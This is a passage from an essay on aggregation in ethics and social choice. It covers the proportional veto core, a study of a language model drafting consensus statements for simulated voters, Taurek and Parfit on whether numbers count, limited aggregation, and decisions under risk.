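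Chooi and colleagues tested much smaller samples on synthetic opinions. For each of six topics, they had the language model gpt-5-mini play 100 fictional people, write a statement for each and rank all the statements from each person's point of view. They applied the voting rules to samples of only 20 people and 20 statements. They then calculated the smallest margin at which no coalition of the 100 people would block the winner, so lower figures are better. The Borda count in the table gives each statement points based on its position on each ballot.

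| Method | Abortion | Trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0014 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0025 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0033 |
| Most first choices | 0.0865 | 0.0128 |
| New statement by a model that knows only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.0200 |
| New statement by a model that sees the 20 statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0095 |
| Random statement from the 100 | 0.0609 | 0.0072 |

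Veto by consumption did best on every topic, as expected when success is measured by the core. On all six topics, choosing the statement with the most first choices did worse than picking one at random. The Schulze rule's figures are higher than those for veto by consumption but still close to zero, so the case against it rests more on what it could do to a minority than on its results here. On four of the six topics, the Schulze rule's choice also beat every statement the language model composed.

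The model did much worse when all the voters were conservatives. On abortion, its statement needed a margin of 0.28 when the model was given only the topic, and 0.11 when it was also given descriptions of the 20 people. The statement chosen by veto by consumption needed 0.0013. A compromise written by a model can evidently be a poor guide to what a particular group would accept. Newer models may write better statements, and real people may be less predictable than fictional ones.

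The drafting model also affects the result. Suppose half the people prefer one statement, half prefer another, and the model writes the first 51% of the time. The people who prefer the first can then block the second, but the others can't block the first. Chooi and colleagues accept that people need to find the source of the statements broadly acceptable. In their experiment, each voter supplied one statement. This is fairer than relying on the model's tendencies, but it lets a large group fill most of the list.

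### Numbers without intensities

The proportional veto core is still a form of aggregation. Towns 1 and 2 can block C because there are two of them, even though Town 3 would gain five more units from C than from A. If another town with Town 3's preferences joined, the two sides would have equal veto power. The core limits what a majority can impose, but within those limits larger groups prevail over smaller ones.

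A proportional veto doesn't add up gains and losses, however, so Town 3 blocks B whether B would leave it one unit worse off or a hundred. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, see this as an advantage when an AI system has to combine the aims of several people. Each person gives every outcome a numerical reward, and the system needs one policy for how to act in each situation. If it maximises the sum of the rewards, doubling one person's numbers can change the policy, even though that person's preferences haven't changed. They instead let x% of the people veto x% of the possible policies, measured by their volume in a mathematical space. Ray Chaudhury et al. (2024), in *Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core*, had already used a proportional veto based on rankings to train a single model for participants with different data.

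Ignoring intensity protects people from anyone who exaggerates, but it counts a mild dislike as much as a disaster. Suppose B would save lives in Towns 1 and 2 and cost Town 3 a few pounds. Town 3 could still block B if it was the town's worst option out of four.

Chooi and colleagues point out that a group can take intensities into account again by giving more weight to options with greater total benefits. Suppose each town measures every option's benefit relative to its own worst option, then scales its figures to add up to 1. Averaged across the towns, these figures give B 44% of the weight, C 28%, A 24% and Q 3%. Town 3 can no longer block B, because the options it prefers to B have 56% of the weight, less than the two thirds it needs. Towns 1 and 2 can block A, because B alone has more than the one third they need. The core changes from {A} to {B}, the project the towns would also choose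 by adding up their gains.

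## Must a principle that can be justified to each person ignore numbers?

Under a proportional veto, larger groups can block more options. Thomas Nagel instead wanted to settle conflicts by how each person fares, however many people are on each side. In a 1979 essay on equality, he proposed imagining a situation from each person's point of view separately and looking for a result acceptable to each. Because no result will please everybody when interests conflict, he arrived at the rule of choosing the result whose strongest objection is weakest. Muñoz (2024) quotes the essay in *Each Counts for One*: "In a perfectly unanimous morality the only number that counts is one."

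Scanlon's contractualism has a similar structure, because only individuals can reasonably reject a principle. Zhang (2024) explains in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* that this excludes aggregation in two ways. I can't object to a principle on the grounds that it lowers total well-being, since a lower total isn't in itself a loss to me. Nor can I combine my objection with yours to make a stronger one.

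My objection has to concern me, though it needn't be about my well-being. Munoz-Dardé (2019, *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity*) notes that Scanlon doesn't allow direct appeals to the value of natural beauty or cultural goods. If somebody proposes to fill the Grand Canyon with rubbish, the canyon's beauty isn't by itself an objection of this kind, but a person who wants to visit the canyon has one.

### The strongest complaint decides

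One simple way to apply this to the three towns is to measure a town's complaint against an option by how much less the town would get from that option than from its favourite. This is only a rough model of Scanlon's test, because the test applies to general principles rather than single projects.

| Option | Town 1's complaint | Town 2's complaint | Town 3's complaint | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
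| Q (no project) | 10 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| A | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 9 | 7 | 0 | 9 |

The largest complaint is smallest under A, so A is chosen. If a hundred more towns joined, each with the same gains as Town 1, the last column would stay the same and A would still be chosen, even though B's total gain would be 1,017 and A's only 408.

This method needs information that the Pareto ordering does not. Preferring A to B requires judging that Town 3's loss of 7 is worse than Town 1's loss of 6. If Town 3 is poor and each unit matters twice as much there, its complaints double to 12, 10, 14 and 0, and C becomes the best option. The method therefore weighs different people's complaints against each other, but only one at a time.

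It can also be unstable. When the towns compared only A and B, B won because Town 3 would lose only 2 units by getting B instead of A. With C on the list, Town 3 measures its loss against the 6 units it would get from C, so its complaint against B rises from 2 to 7. Removing C would switch the choice from A back to B, even though C wasn't going to win. Whoever draws up the list of alternatives can therefore influence the result, as with the proportional veto.

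### The transmitter room

In Scanlon's best-known example, equipment has fallen on the arm of a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is mashed and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match. The match has another hour to run, and Jones's injury won't get worse if the rescuers wait.

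Suppose an official decides that Jones's hour of shocks is as bad as a million people each missing fifteen minutes of football. If two million are watching, anyone adding up the losses will leave Jones where he is. Rescuers using Scanlon's method compare Jones with one viewer at a time. No viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his, so the rescuers should switch off the transmitter at once, however many people are watching.

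Many people find this attractive because the rescuers could explain their choice to any viewer, but it is hard to imagine what they could say to Jones if they waited. They could tell him about the total disappointment they had avoided, but no single person would have felt all of it. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, doubted that the example captures common moral convictions, and joked that some members of Harvard's philosophy department might rescue Jones immediately. The example does rest on an intuition that some people may not share.

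The same method gives a much less attractive result when each person in the larger group has as much to lose as the person on their own.

### Taurek's coin

In a case that John Taurek took from the philosopher Philippa Foot, six people will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs a fifth of it. If we compare David with any one of the five, both would die without the drug, so neither has the stronger complaint.

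Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, argued that there is no general duty to save the five. In one of his arguments, David owns the drug. Taurek thought David may use it to save himself, and that the five would be murderers if they attacked him to get it. Taurek also imagined owning the drug himself and having David as a friend. If David may give priority to his own life, Taurek thought, a friend may do the same on his behalf. But liking David more wouldn't release an owner from a real duty to save the five, just as it wouldn't excuse breaking a contract to deliver the drug to them. Taurek concluded that the owner never had such a duty.

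Taurek also rejected the usual reason for saving the five, which is that five deaths are worse than one. David could ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose by dying, and so would David, but none of the five would lose more because four others died too. Taurek would save five valuable objects from a fire rather than one because together they would be worth more to him, but with people he cared about what each of them would lose.

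If all six were strangers, Taurek would toss a coin to give each an even chance, and he would do the same with fifty people on one side. Muñoz points out that Taurek thought a rescuer could also simply choose either group, though many readers have taken him to mean that everyone must toss a coin. But the rescuer can't let somebody die for no reason, for example by saving four of the five when there is enough of the drug for all of them.

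### Parfit's reply

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, argued against inferring what anyone else may do from what David may do. Most people think I may save my own arm instead of a stranger's life. It doesn't follow that I may save one stranger's arm instead of another stranger's life, because my permission depends on the arm being mine. Taurek accepted that a bystander could save the arm, but Parfit could think of nobody else who held the combination of views behind this. Contractualists don't hold it, since the person who would die has a much stronger complaint than the one who would lose an arm.

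The permission to save a friend instead of five strangers can be explained in a similar way. Someone who lets a friend die to save the five suffers a terrible loss, and morality plausibly doesn't demand this. A rescuer who knows none of the six would suffer no such loss, so can't use it to justify saving the one.

Parfit then defended adding up different people's suffering. Fifty headaches spread over a lifetime could be worse for one person than a single migraine, although that person never feels them all at once. He argued that if we can sum these headaches, we can also sum headaches felt by fifty different people. David can accept that five deaths are worse than one and still want to live, because it isn't a moral defect to refuse such a large sacrifice.

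These replies seriously weaken Taurek's argument from ownership and friendship. The reply about headaches is less conclusive. It shows that we can understand a total across several people, but a critic can still say that the total doesn't matter morally. If fifty people have one headache each, each person has a separate complaint about one headache, unlike somebody who suffers all fifty.

### Breaking the tie

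Frances Kamm and Scanlon tried to justify saving the larger group without using totals. Suppose Al is starving on one island and Bob and Cait are starving on another, and a boat can reach only one island in time. If Cait weren't there, Al's claim would balance Bob's and the rescuer could go either way. If the rescuer may still go either way once Cait is there, her presence has made no difference, and she can object that the rescuer is ignoring the value of her life. To answer her, the rescuer must let her claim break the tie and save Bob and Cait. Bob could make the same objection, with Cait's claim balancing Al's.

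The philosopher Michael Otsuka replied that this argument covertly relies on aggregation. Henning (2023), in *Numbers without aggregation*, finds the objection convincing. If we compare people one by one, Al ties with Bob and Al ties with Cait, and nothing breaks either tie. Cait's claim can make a difference only if it is combined with Bob's, so that the two together outweigh Al's. According to Henning, Kamm came to agree that the argument is open to this objection. Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and two moral methods*, traced part of the dispute to different conceptions of what comparing people in pairs involves. Scanlon later wrote that the part of his book about aggregation had seemed to him the least satisfactory.

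Even if Cait is entitled to make a difference, she might do so by improving her island's odds. A lottery weighted by numbers would give Al's island a one-third chance and Cait's a two-thirds chance. The table compares the methods for David and the five.

| Method | David's chance | Chance for each of the five | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the larger group | 0% | 100% | 5 |
| Weighted lottery | 17% | 83% | 4.3 |
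| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 3 |

When one person is on one side and n people are on the other, the weighted lottery saves (n − 1)/(n + 1) fewer lives on average than always saving the larger group. The difference is always less than one life. If n is a million, a coin toss would save about half a million fewer lives on average than saving the larger group. Taurek would care about neither average, but a person who wants to give everybody some chance without ignoring numbers has good reason to prefer the weighted lottery.

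Zhang objects that a lottery is inappropriate when there is more reason to do one thing than another. Nobody would hold a lottery between saving one person's life and saving another's arm, even one weighted towards the life. So if there is more reason to save the larger group, the rescuer should simply save it. Defenders of lotteries can answer that people who would each lose their lives have equal claims, unlike the two people in Zhang's example, and that people with equal claims should each get a chance.

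### Does equality settle it?

Both sides say they treat people as equals. Parfit thought giving each life equal weight was the reason to save more of them, and Taurek thought tossing a coin best expressed equal concern. Muñoz argues that equality doesn't favour either view, because each corresponds to a voting rule that treats all voters alike. If people vote for their own rescue, saving the greater number is like majority rule. Taurek's view is like unanimity, since no group, however large, can outvote a single person who would lose as much as each of them.

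The tie-breaking argument therefore relies not only on equality but also on positive responsiveness, the condition in May's theorem that lets one extra vote break a tie. Unanimity doesn't satisfy this condition, but it does give people the power to create ties. If Al, Bob and Cait were all on the second island, the rescuer would have to go there. If Al is on the first island instead, the rescuer may go to either, so Al turns a certain defeat into a tie. Muñoz sees no reason why equality should require the power to break ties but not the power to create them.

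Kamm also argued from the value of outcomes. Saving Bob and Cait is better than saving only Bob, because Cait gains and nobody loses. Saving only Bob is exactly as good as saving only Al, since the two lives matter equally. Saving Bob and Cait must therefore be better than saving only Al. The first step describes a Pareto improvement, and anyone who accepts the second will find it hard to avoid the conclusion.

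But Taurek can deny the second step. Under the Pareto ordering, A and C weren't equally good, because A+ was better than A but not better than C. In the same way, Al's death and Bob's are bad for different people, so neither is worse, but they may not be interchangeable. Philosophers call such options "on a par". Muñoz notes that Kamm and Parfit themselves think different people's lives are related in roughly this way.

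A third attempt, by Nien-hê Hsieh, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman, starts from the idea that a rescuer should share out a scarce good as equally as possible. Giving armour to five soldiers seems closer to equal shares than giving it to one. But if we measure inequality by adding up the gaps between every pair of soldiers, both options produce five gaps, and giving the armour to nobody produces none. Muñoz thinks they are really defending a duty to spread goods widely, which may be a good idea but doesn't follow from equality.

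Muñoz finds Taurek's conclusion close to incredible but suspects that no argument from premises both sides share can refute it. He may be right, though most moral arguments would fail if they had to start from premises that every opponent accepted.

### Letting the castaways vote

Henning takes the comparison with voting more literally. The people on the islands have their lives at stake, so they should decide where the boat goes. They can share influence over that decision even though the islands can't share a rescue. Henning uses May's theorem to argue that majority rule gives each person as much influence as impartiality allows. If Al, Bob and Cait each vote for their own rescue, the boat goes to the second island.

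On this view, the rescuer's duty is to follow the vote, which usually, but not always, means saving more people. If all three radio the boat to ask for a coin toss, the captain should toss a coin, even if the captain thinks this is a tragic mistake. If there is no radio, the captain should do what they would probably choose. Henning compares this to a fire at a friend's house. If I know she would want her stamp collection saved before her diary, I should tell the firefighters to save the stamps, even if I think she would be better off with the diary. In this hypothetical vote, Al knows which island he is on, unlike the people in the agreements that constitutional theorists imagine, who don't know their own positions.

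Drawing one person's vote at random would also give everyone an equal say, and would produce the weighted lottery if people voted for themselves. Henning replies that if chances matter, people should be able to vote on the chances too, but then one person could get the chance they want against everyone else's wishes. Suppose eight of nine people vote to give the first island a 90% chance, and the ninth wants 80%. By voting for 0%, the ninth person lowers the overall chance to 8/9 of 90%, which is 80%.

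Henning says a majority vote avoids aggregation because its purpose is to distribute power equally, not to satisfy as many people as possible. But by Henning's argument alone, a captain who ignores the radio and goes to the larger group has wronged the castaways as much as one who ignores it and goes to Al. Most people would think the second captain had done something worse. Henning allows that there may be other reasons to save more people, but those reasons would need a separate defence. Muñoz adds that the argument assumes positive responsiveness without deriving it from impartiality, so Taurek could reject the argument at that point.

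Henning doesn't extend the argument to cutting off Al's arm to save Bob and Cait. In the island case, all three will die if nobody decides anything, so they all have an interest in reaching a decision. Al has no such interest if the only threat to him is losing his arm.

### A complaint that grows with numbers

Zhang returns to individual complaints and tries to show that Bob has one of his own. A rescuer who saves Al treats his life as important enough to justify letting two people die. Bob's life is equally important, and saving him would mean letting only one person die. Bob can therefore ask why the rescuer, who would give up two lives for Al, isn't even more willing to give up one for him. Cait can ask the same question, and neither needs to mention the other's complaint.

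If Bob were one of a million people on the island, his complaint would be stronger, because the rescuer would be giving up a million lives for Al while declining to give up one for Bob. The tie-breaking argument can't explain this, since it gives Bob the same complaint whether he has one companion or a billion. Zhang also answers a question the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe asked about such cases: who has been wronged if the rescuer saves Al? Zhang thinks the rescuer has wronged everyone on the other island, whereas a rescuer who merely failed to bring about the best total would have wronged nobody in particular.

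Zhang distinguishes the reasons for accepting a rule from what the rule requires people to consider. The reasons must all be individual, but individuals can have reasons to want a rule that takes account of numbers. The argument's weak point is its assumption that two deaths are worse than one, which Taurek would deny, as Muñoz observes. It is therefore more useful to contractualists like Scanlon, who seems to accept that it is impersonally better if more people live but doesn't let anyone use this as a complaint. It lets them include the number of lives in each person's complaint, though critics can fairly say that the argument still depends heavily on the total.

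### What each side has to accept

Anyone who agrees with Taurek must accept that a rescuer may let a million strangers die to save one. A weighted lottery makes this outcome extremely unlikely, but its supporters must approve of it if Al wins. Both can at least tell Al that he had a chance, which someone who always saves the larger group cannot.

Those who follow Parfit and add up losses avoid these results, but they need another way to justify rescuing Jones from the transmitter room. Parfit considered giving priority to whoever would be worst off, and found that this covers fewer cases than it seems to. Suppose many people spent yesterday in agony and face minor pain today, while one other person had minor pain yesterday and faces agony today. Whichever side we help, each person on the other side will have had one day of agony and one of minor pain. The one person wouldn't be worse off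 than the many, so the rule gives no reason to help them first.

Contractualists have to either let numbers affect what each person can complain about, as Zhang does, or follow a vote that might go against saving more people, unless they say that the duty to save the larger group comes from outside contractualism, because more survivors is a better outcome. Zhang thinks this last option concedes too much, since helping other people is a central part of what we owe them. Contractualists must also explain why the numbers don't count against Jones, so many of them let numbers count only among claims of similar seriousness.

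None of these views gives people an actual veto. If Al could block a trip to the second island, and Bob and Cait could each block a trip to the first, the boat might never leave and all three would die. Reasonable rejection doesn't allow this result, because all three object more strongly to a principle that lets the boat stay in harbour than anyone would object to one that sends it out.

The difference also matters for the towns. Suppose Town 1's gain from B rises from 10 to 12, and nothing else changes. Its complaint against A becomes 8, which exceeds Town 3's complaint of 7 against B, so B is chosen. A town with a veto could still refuse B, or refuse a fair payment in the hope of a bigger one. In Scanlon's theory, Town 3 can still refuse, but its refusal doesn't count if others would have a stronger objection to every alternative. This removes the reward for holding out, but somebody has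 to judge whose objection is stronger, and Town 3 may sincerely disagree with that judgment.

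## Can small benefits to many be barred from outweighing a grave loss to one?

Many people would save five strangers from death rather than one, but would also rescue Jones from the transmitter room no matter how many people were watching the match. Limited aggregation tries to reconcile these views by letting numbers count only among claims of comparable seriousness. Scanlon suggested in 1998 that the number of lesser harms matters only if those harms are serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. Voorhoeve's *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014) developed this idea into a precise rule, which philosophers call the relevance view.

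### One life against many smaller harms

Under Voorhoeve's rule, a person's claim to be helped is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would be without help. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The decision-maker then chooses the option that satisfies the largest total of the claims that count, weighted by their strength.

Suppose claims have the following strengths, and a claim counts if it is at least a hundredth as strong as the strongest claim against it.

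| Harm | Strength of claim | Does it count against a life? |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1,000 | Yes |
| Loss of a leg | 10 | Yes |
| Loss of a finger | 1 | No |
| A day's headache | 0.001 | No |

If a hospital can save either one patient's life or 200 patients' legs, it should save the legs, because they count and their total of 2,000 outweighs the life. With only 50 patients, the legs would total 500, and the hospital should save the life. Two million headaches also total 2,000, so someone who added up all the claims would cure them and let the patient die. On the relevance view, headaches don't count against a life, so the hospital should save the patient even if it could instead cure two trillion headaches.

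In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015), Voorhoeve asks whether a person could permissibly put their own claim ahead of the strongest competing one, instead of using a fixed fraction. Someone who could use their own money either to avoid becoming paraplegic or to save a stranger's life may choose to avoid paraplegia. Losing a leg is plausibly serious enough too. But nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so each headache sufferer, taken alone, should agree that the life comes first.

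Parfit warned against inferring what a bystander may do from what people may do for themselves. Voorhoeve's test partly avoids this mistake because it uses what people may do for themselves only to determine whose claims go into the total. A bystander must still save one person's life rather than another person's leg.

The philosopher John Halstead objected that there are endless ways to combine adding up claims with comparing them one by one, and that choosing this one because it gives the desired answers is arbitrary. Voorhoeve replied that principles normally draw some support from the judgements they explain. That is reasonable, but it makes the view depend on how widely people share those judgements. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people in which 64% thought that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but that no number of headaches could. Another 31% thought neither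 could, and 4% thought both could. Most participants were philosophy students or members of a philosophers' mailing list, so the general public may think differently.

Public reaction to a real decision also provides some evidence. In 1990, officials in Oregon ranked treatments for Medicaid, the public insurance for poor people, by cost-effectiveness. They put capping teeth ahead of treating fatal appendicitis, which outraged the public. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, pointed out that health systems still spend money on minor ailments without much protest. Voorhoeve answered that a cold occasionally turns into a deadly lung infection, and that people may pay more into a system that also treats their minor complaints, so treating those complaints needn't take money away from saving lives.

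### Adding a third group

Suppose the hospital can save either 200 legs or 10,000 fingers. A claim to keep a finger is a tenth as strong as a claim to keep a leg, so the fingers count, and they outweigh the legs by 10,000 to 2,000. Then the hospital learns that it could instead save one person from death. Once it has that option, the fingers no longer count, and the legs outweigh the life by 2,000 to 1,000. The option of saving that person therefore leads the hospital to save the legs instead of the fingers, even though it lets the person die.

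Halstead, Parfit and others found this absurd because the hospital would have a reason to investigate whether it could save the dying patient even though it knew it wouldn't. They also asked how respect for that patient could require saving other people's legs.

Voorhoeve compares the case to a promise. Suppose you have a spare room and would rather live alone. You may turn away an asylum seeker, because taking one in would be generous but isn't your duty. Then a friend whom you once promised the room asks to stay. You can no longer choose to live alone, but you may take in the asylum seeker instead of the friend. The friend's request changes what you may do, even if the friend doesn't get the room. This is a good answer to the charge of irrationality, but it does less to justify the outcome to the 10,000 people who each lose a finger because of a claim that the hospital doesn't satisfy.

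### Mixed groups

So far everyone in a group has faced the same harm. In *On Limited Aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) showed that mixed groups create a worse problem, because it is unclear which claim the others must be compared with. Suppose a medical ship can reach one of two islands. On the first, 10,000 people will lose a finger, and on the second, 200 people will lose a leg. The ship heads for the first island, and the crew then hears that somebody there is also dying.

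If every claim has to be compared with the strongest claim anywhere, the fingers no longer count. The second island then wins by 2,000 to 1,000, and the ship must turn round because of the news that it could also save a life at its original destination.

Comparing each claim only with claims on the other island avoids this result but leads to another. Suppose the first island has one dying person and the second has 101 people who will each lose a leg. The second wins by 1,010 to 1,000. Now add to the first island 20 people who will each lose a finger, and add a million such people to the second. The 20 count because they are competing against legs, but the million don't because they are competing against a life. The first island now wins by 1,020 to 1,010, although the second has gained far more people with the same claim.

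Tomlin feared that no rule of comparison could avoid both problems, although Mann (2026) still defends the relevance view against prominent objections. Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, proposes a more modest version. If one person has a much stronger claim than anybody on the other side, that person comes first. Otherwise we should bring about the best outcome, which may mean counting every claim, however small. This gives sensible answers for both pairs of islands. But if we take the rule literally, its protection is fragile. It puts saving one patient's life ahead of preventing two million headaches, but if one person who will lose a leg joins the headache sufferers, all the headaches count and the patient dies.

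### Splitting a decision in two

In 2018 the philosopher Joe Horton argued that all forms of limited aggregation face a "fatal dilemma". Hart restates the argument with hospital wards in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. In a version that uses the strengths given above, Ward 1 has one dying patient, Ward 2 has 150 patients who will lose a leg, Ward 3 has 101 who will lose a leg, and Ward 4 has 10,000 who will lose a finger.

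| Choice | Ward to treat |
|---|---|
| Ward 1 or Ward 3 | Ward 3 |
| Ward 2 or Ward 4 | Ward 4 |
| Ward 1 or Ward 4 | Ward 1 |
| Ward 2 or Ward 3 | Ward 2 |

Suppose the hospital must treat either Wards 1 and 2 together or Wards 3 and 4 together. The answers in the top two rows support treating Wards 3 and 4, and those in the bottom two support treating Wards 1 and 2, although both pairs of rows involve the same patients. Either choice will contradict one pair of answers.

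Hart's reasoning favours Wards 1 and 2. Ward 1 beats Ward 4 on its own, and it would be absurd if adding 150 leg patients to Ward 1's side and only 101 to Ward 4's reversed the result. Hart accepts that combining two winners can then produce a loser, but compares this to football, where the side with the better player in every position can lose to a side that plays well together. Claims also interact, since the fingers don't count once the dying patient is involved. This defence against the charge of incoherence is convincing, but it means that an administrator can change who gets treated by making two decisions instead of one.

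### The two tyrannies

These reversals arise because the relevance view doesn't provide a fixed ranking of outcomes. In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010), the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden investigated whether a fixed ranking could give similar protection. Such a ranking might let tiny gains to enough well-off people justify a large sacrifice by the worst off. They proved that ruling this out can mean letting a tiny gain to the worst off justify substantial sacrifices by any number of well-off people.

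According to the theorem, any ranking of outcomes that meets five conditions must give the worst off absolute priority. The ranking must be transitive. It must put one outcome above another if everybody is better off in the first (weak Pareto). Transferring well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, must not make the outcome worse (the Pigou-Dalton principle). Copying everybody the same number of times must not change how two outcomes compare (replication invariance). Finally, some large gain to a poor person who is among the worst off must justify some smaller loss to each of the richest people, however many there are (minimal non-aggregation).

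To see why, suppose a gain of 10 to one poor person justifies a loss of 1 to every rich person. A society has one poor person with 10 units of well-being and nine rich people with 100 each. A proposal would take 1 unit from the poor person and give 10 to each rich person. Now copy the society 200 times.

| Stage | Each of 200 poor people | Each of 1,800 rich people |
|---|---|---|
| Without the proposal | 10 | 100 |
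| With the proposal | 9 | 110 |
| One poor person gains 10, each rich person loses 1 | 19 for one, 9 for the others | 109 |
| The poor share that gain equally | 9.05 | 109 |
| After 11 such rounds | 9.55 | 99 |

By minimal non-aggregation, the gain in each round makes things no worse, and by the Pigou-Dalton principle, neither does the sharing. The last row is therefore at least as good as the proposal. But everybody does better in the first row than in the last, so rejecting the proposal must be better than adopting it. By replication invariance, the same is true in the original society of ten. If the poor person lost only 0.01, the argument would work with 20,000 copies. Larger gains for the rich would only require more rounds and more copies.

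Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, describe a ranking that avoids the problem by giving up replication invariance. It gives the best-off person's well-being a weight of 1, the next person's a weight of 2, the next 4, and so on. For two people, (3, 10) scores 10 + 2 × 3 = 16 and beats (5, 5), which scores 15. Doubling the population reverses the ranking, since (5, 5, 5, 5) scores 75 and (3, 3, 10, 10) scores 66. The weights also grow so quickly that, among 31 people, the worst-off person's weight is over a billion times the best-off person's.

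Sakamoto (2023), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, looks for a more practical compromise. A transitive ranking that respects weak Pareto can't satisfy minimal non-aggregation if large gains to some fixed number of people, say 1,000, must always justify a small loss to one person. This holds even without replication invariance. Requiring the large gains to go to a fixed share of the population instead, say 60%, can avoid the conflict. But then 600 winners would be enough in a village of 1,000 and might be too few in a city of a million, even if the decision affected nobody else there.

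Fleurbaey and Tungodden later surveyed participants in Britain and Norway with the economist Frank Cowell. A majority rejected both tyrannies. One participant thought that losing £1 would hardly affect somebody earning £50,000, while a large gain would help a person on £10,000 to live decently. Another thought a £1 loss was worth accepting if the £100 that rich people gained might create jobs. Each opinion is sensible by itself, and the two conflict only if the population is large enough for the argument from copying to work, so a village council might hold both without contradiction where a national government might not.

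Many people could also escape the theorem by denying that transfers from richer to poorer are harmless. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, report that a large fraction of participants in surveys and experiments reject the Pigou-Dalton principle. But participants also care strongly about how income differences arose. They may be rejecting transfers from people who earned their money, in which case their answers are weak evidence of what they would think if nobody deserved more than anybody else.

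### Small risks to everyone

In the examples so far, we know who will suffer. When a city opens a road or starts a vaccination programme, officials can often estimate how many people will die, but not who they will be. They can judge such decisions ex ante, by people's prospects before the outcome is known, or ex post, by what happens to them afterwards.

Suppose a virus will give each of a million children a week of fever, a harm of 0.01 on the scale used above. A vaccine prevents the fever but gives each child an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying. That risk is an expected harm of 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.001, so each child has an expected gain of 0.009. Ex ante, nobody has a reason to object, just as all three towns could accept a lottery that might leave one of them worse off. But there is a 63% chance that at least one child will die. Ex post, any death will have been the result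 of sparing the other children a week of fever.

The philosopher Johann Frick defends the ex ante view. As Rüger describes it, we should satisfy the strongest individual claim, measured by what each person can expect in advance from a policy. Since every child can expect to gain, officials may use the vaccine without adding up the children's benefits.

The answer changes if officials learn who will die. Suppose a test shows that the vaccine will certainly kill one child, Mia, and is safe for the rest. The vaccine also spreads from child to child, so nobody can exempt her. Mia now has a claim of 1,000 against the vaccine, and the ex ante view forbids it, yet the expected number of deaths is still one. Frick's defenders can say that officials who know about Mia can't justify the vaccine to her by pointing to her own prospects. Critics can answer that before the test there was also a child who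 was going to suffer, or at least a good chance of one, and that officials shouldn't be able to justify a death by not knowing whose it will be.

The ex ante view can also favour a known victim over a larger number of unknown ones. Suppose officials can either save one person from certain death or protect 1,000 others who each have a 1% chance of dying. If the one person has a claim of 1,000, each of the others has a claim of only 10. On this view officials should save the one person, although on average ten of the others will die.

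Limited aggregation would reverse this decision, because claims of 10 count against a claim of 1,000 and here they add up to 10,000. But if 10,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of dying, each claim is only 1 and doesn't count. Ten people will still die on average, but their deaths no longer count because the risk is spread over more people. Horton (2020) argues from risk in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* that no partly aggregative view can be adequate.

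Rüger thinks contractualists would find what the ex ante view implies very hard to accept, and proposes choosing the option with the lowest expected strongest complaint ex post. With the fever vaccine, the expected strongest complaint is 63% of 1,000, or about 630. Without the vaccine it is only 0.01, so the vaccine is forbidden. If the virus instead killed one child in 10,000, somebody would almost certainly die without the vaccine, so the expected strongest complaint against doing nothing would be about 1,000 and officials could use the vaccine.

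The rule works less well for a larger population. Among 100 million children, at least one death would be practically certain with or without the vaccine, so the two complaints would be almost equal. Officials who compared only the strongest complaints would have hardly any reason to choose the vaccine, even though it would kill about 100 children and the virus about 10,000.

### Would ordinary life be permissible?

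In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried argues that the ex ante view proves too little and the ex post view too much. On the ex ante view, people judge rules by their own prospects, so if risks fall evenly they will roughly favour the greatest total benefit, as Harsanyi's impartial observer does. Contractualists would then reach the same decisions as people who add up benefits, though for a different reason. The two approaches can diverge when risks fall unevenly, for example on people who live beside a chemical plant, but Fried thinks we usually lack the information to act on such differences.

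The ex post view avoids this problem by letting the eventual victim object. Scanlon argued in 1982 that a principle isn't justified merely because a self-interested person with an equal chance of being anyone would choose it. Those it leaves extremely badly off can reasonably object if an alternative would leave nobody nearly as badly off.

But almost every useful activity might kill somebody. Few people would volunteer to die so that others could have a new bridge or avoid chickenpox. Fried argues that if the eventual victims can reject any rule that permits such risks, contractualists will have to forbid nearly everything. She sets aside conduct that is already criminal, because banning it takes away no benefits we care about. The difficult cases are activities that bring a small benefit to many people and a serious danger to a few.

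Contractualists can reply that banning ordinary activities would also kill people. Without roads, ambulances couldn't reach patients, so somebody would have a grave complaint either way. This is a good defence of having roads, but it doesn't justify every journey, because ambulances could still run if nobody drove to football matches.

Speed limits show the difficulty most clearly. Suppose lowering a town's limit would delay each of 100,000 drivers by two minutes a day and save one life every five years. Judged by what eventually happens to each person, a death is far worse than any one driver's delay, so the town should lower the limit. The same argument would support further reductions as long as each saved a life and the delay to each driver remained small compared with a death. The town could stop lowering the limit sooner by arguing that each driver gains more from the saved minutes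 than they lose from the extra risk. But a child who walks to school bears some of that risk and saves no time. To justify the higher limit to that child, the town must point to other ways the child benefits from faster traffic or let the drivers' convenience count against the child's safety.

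## How much could an AI that serves many people decide by consent alone?

A speed limit has to be the same for every driver, but an AI system can give two users different answers to the same question. It can also vary what it does from one occasion to the next. Both make it easier to find something everybody accepts.

### Finding a mixture that everyone accepts

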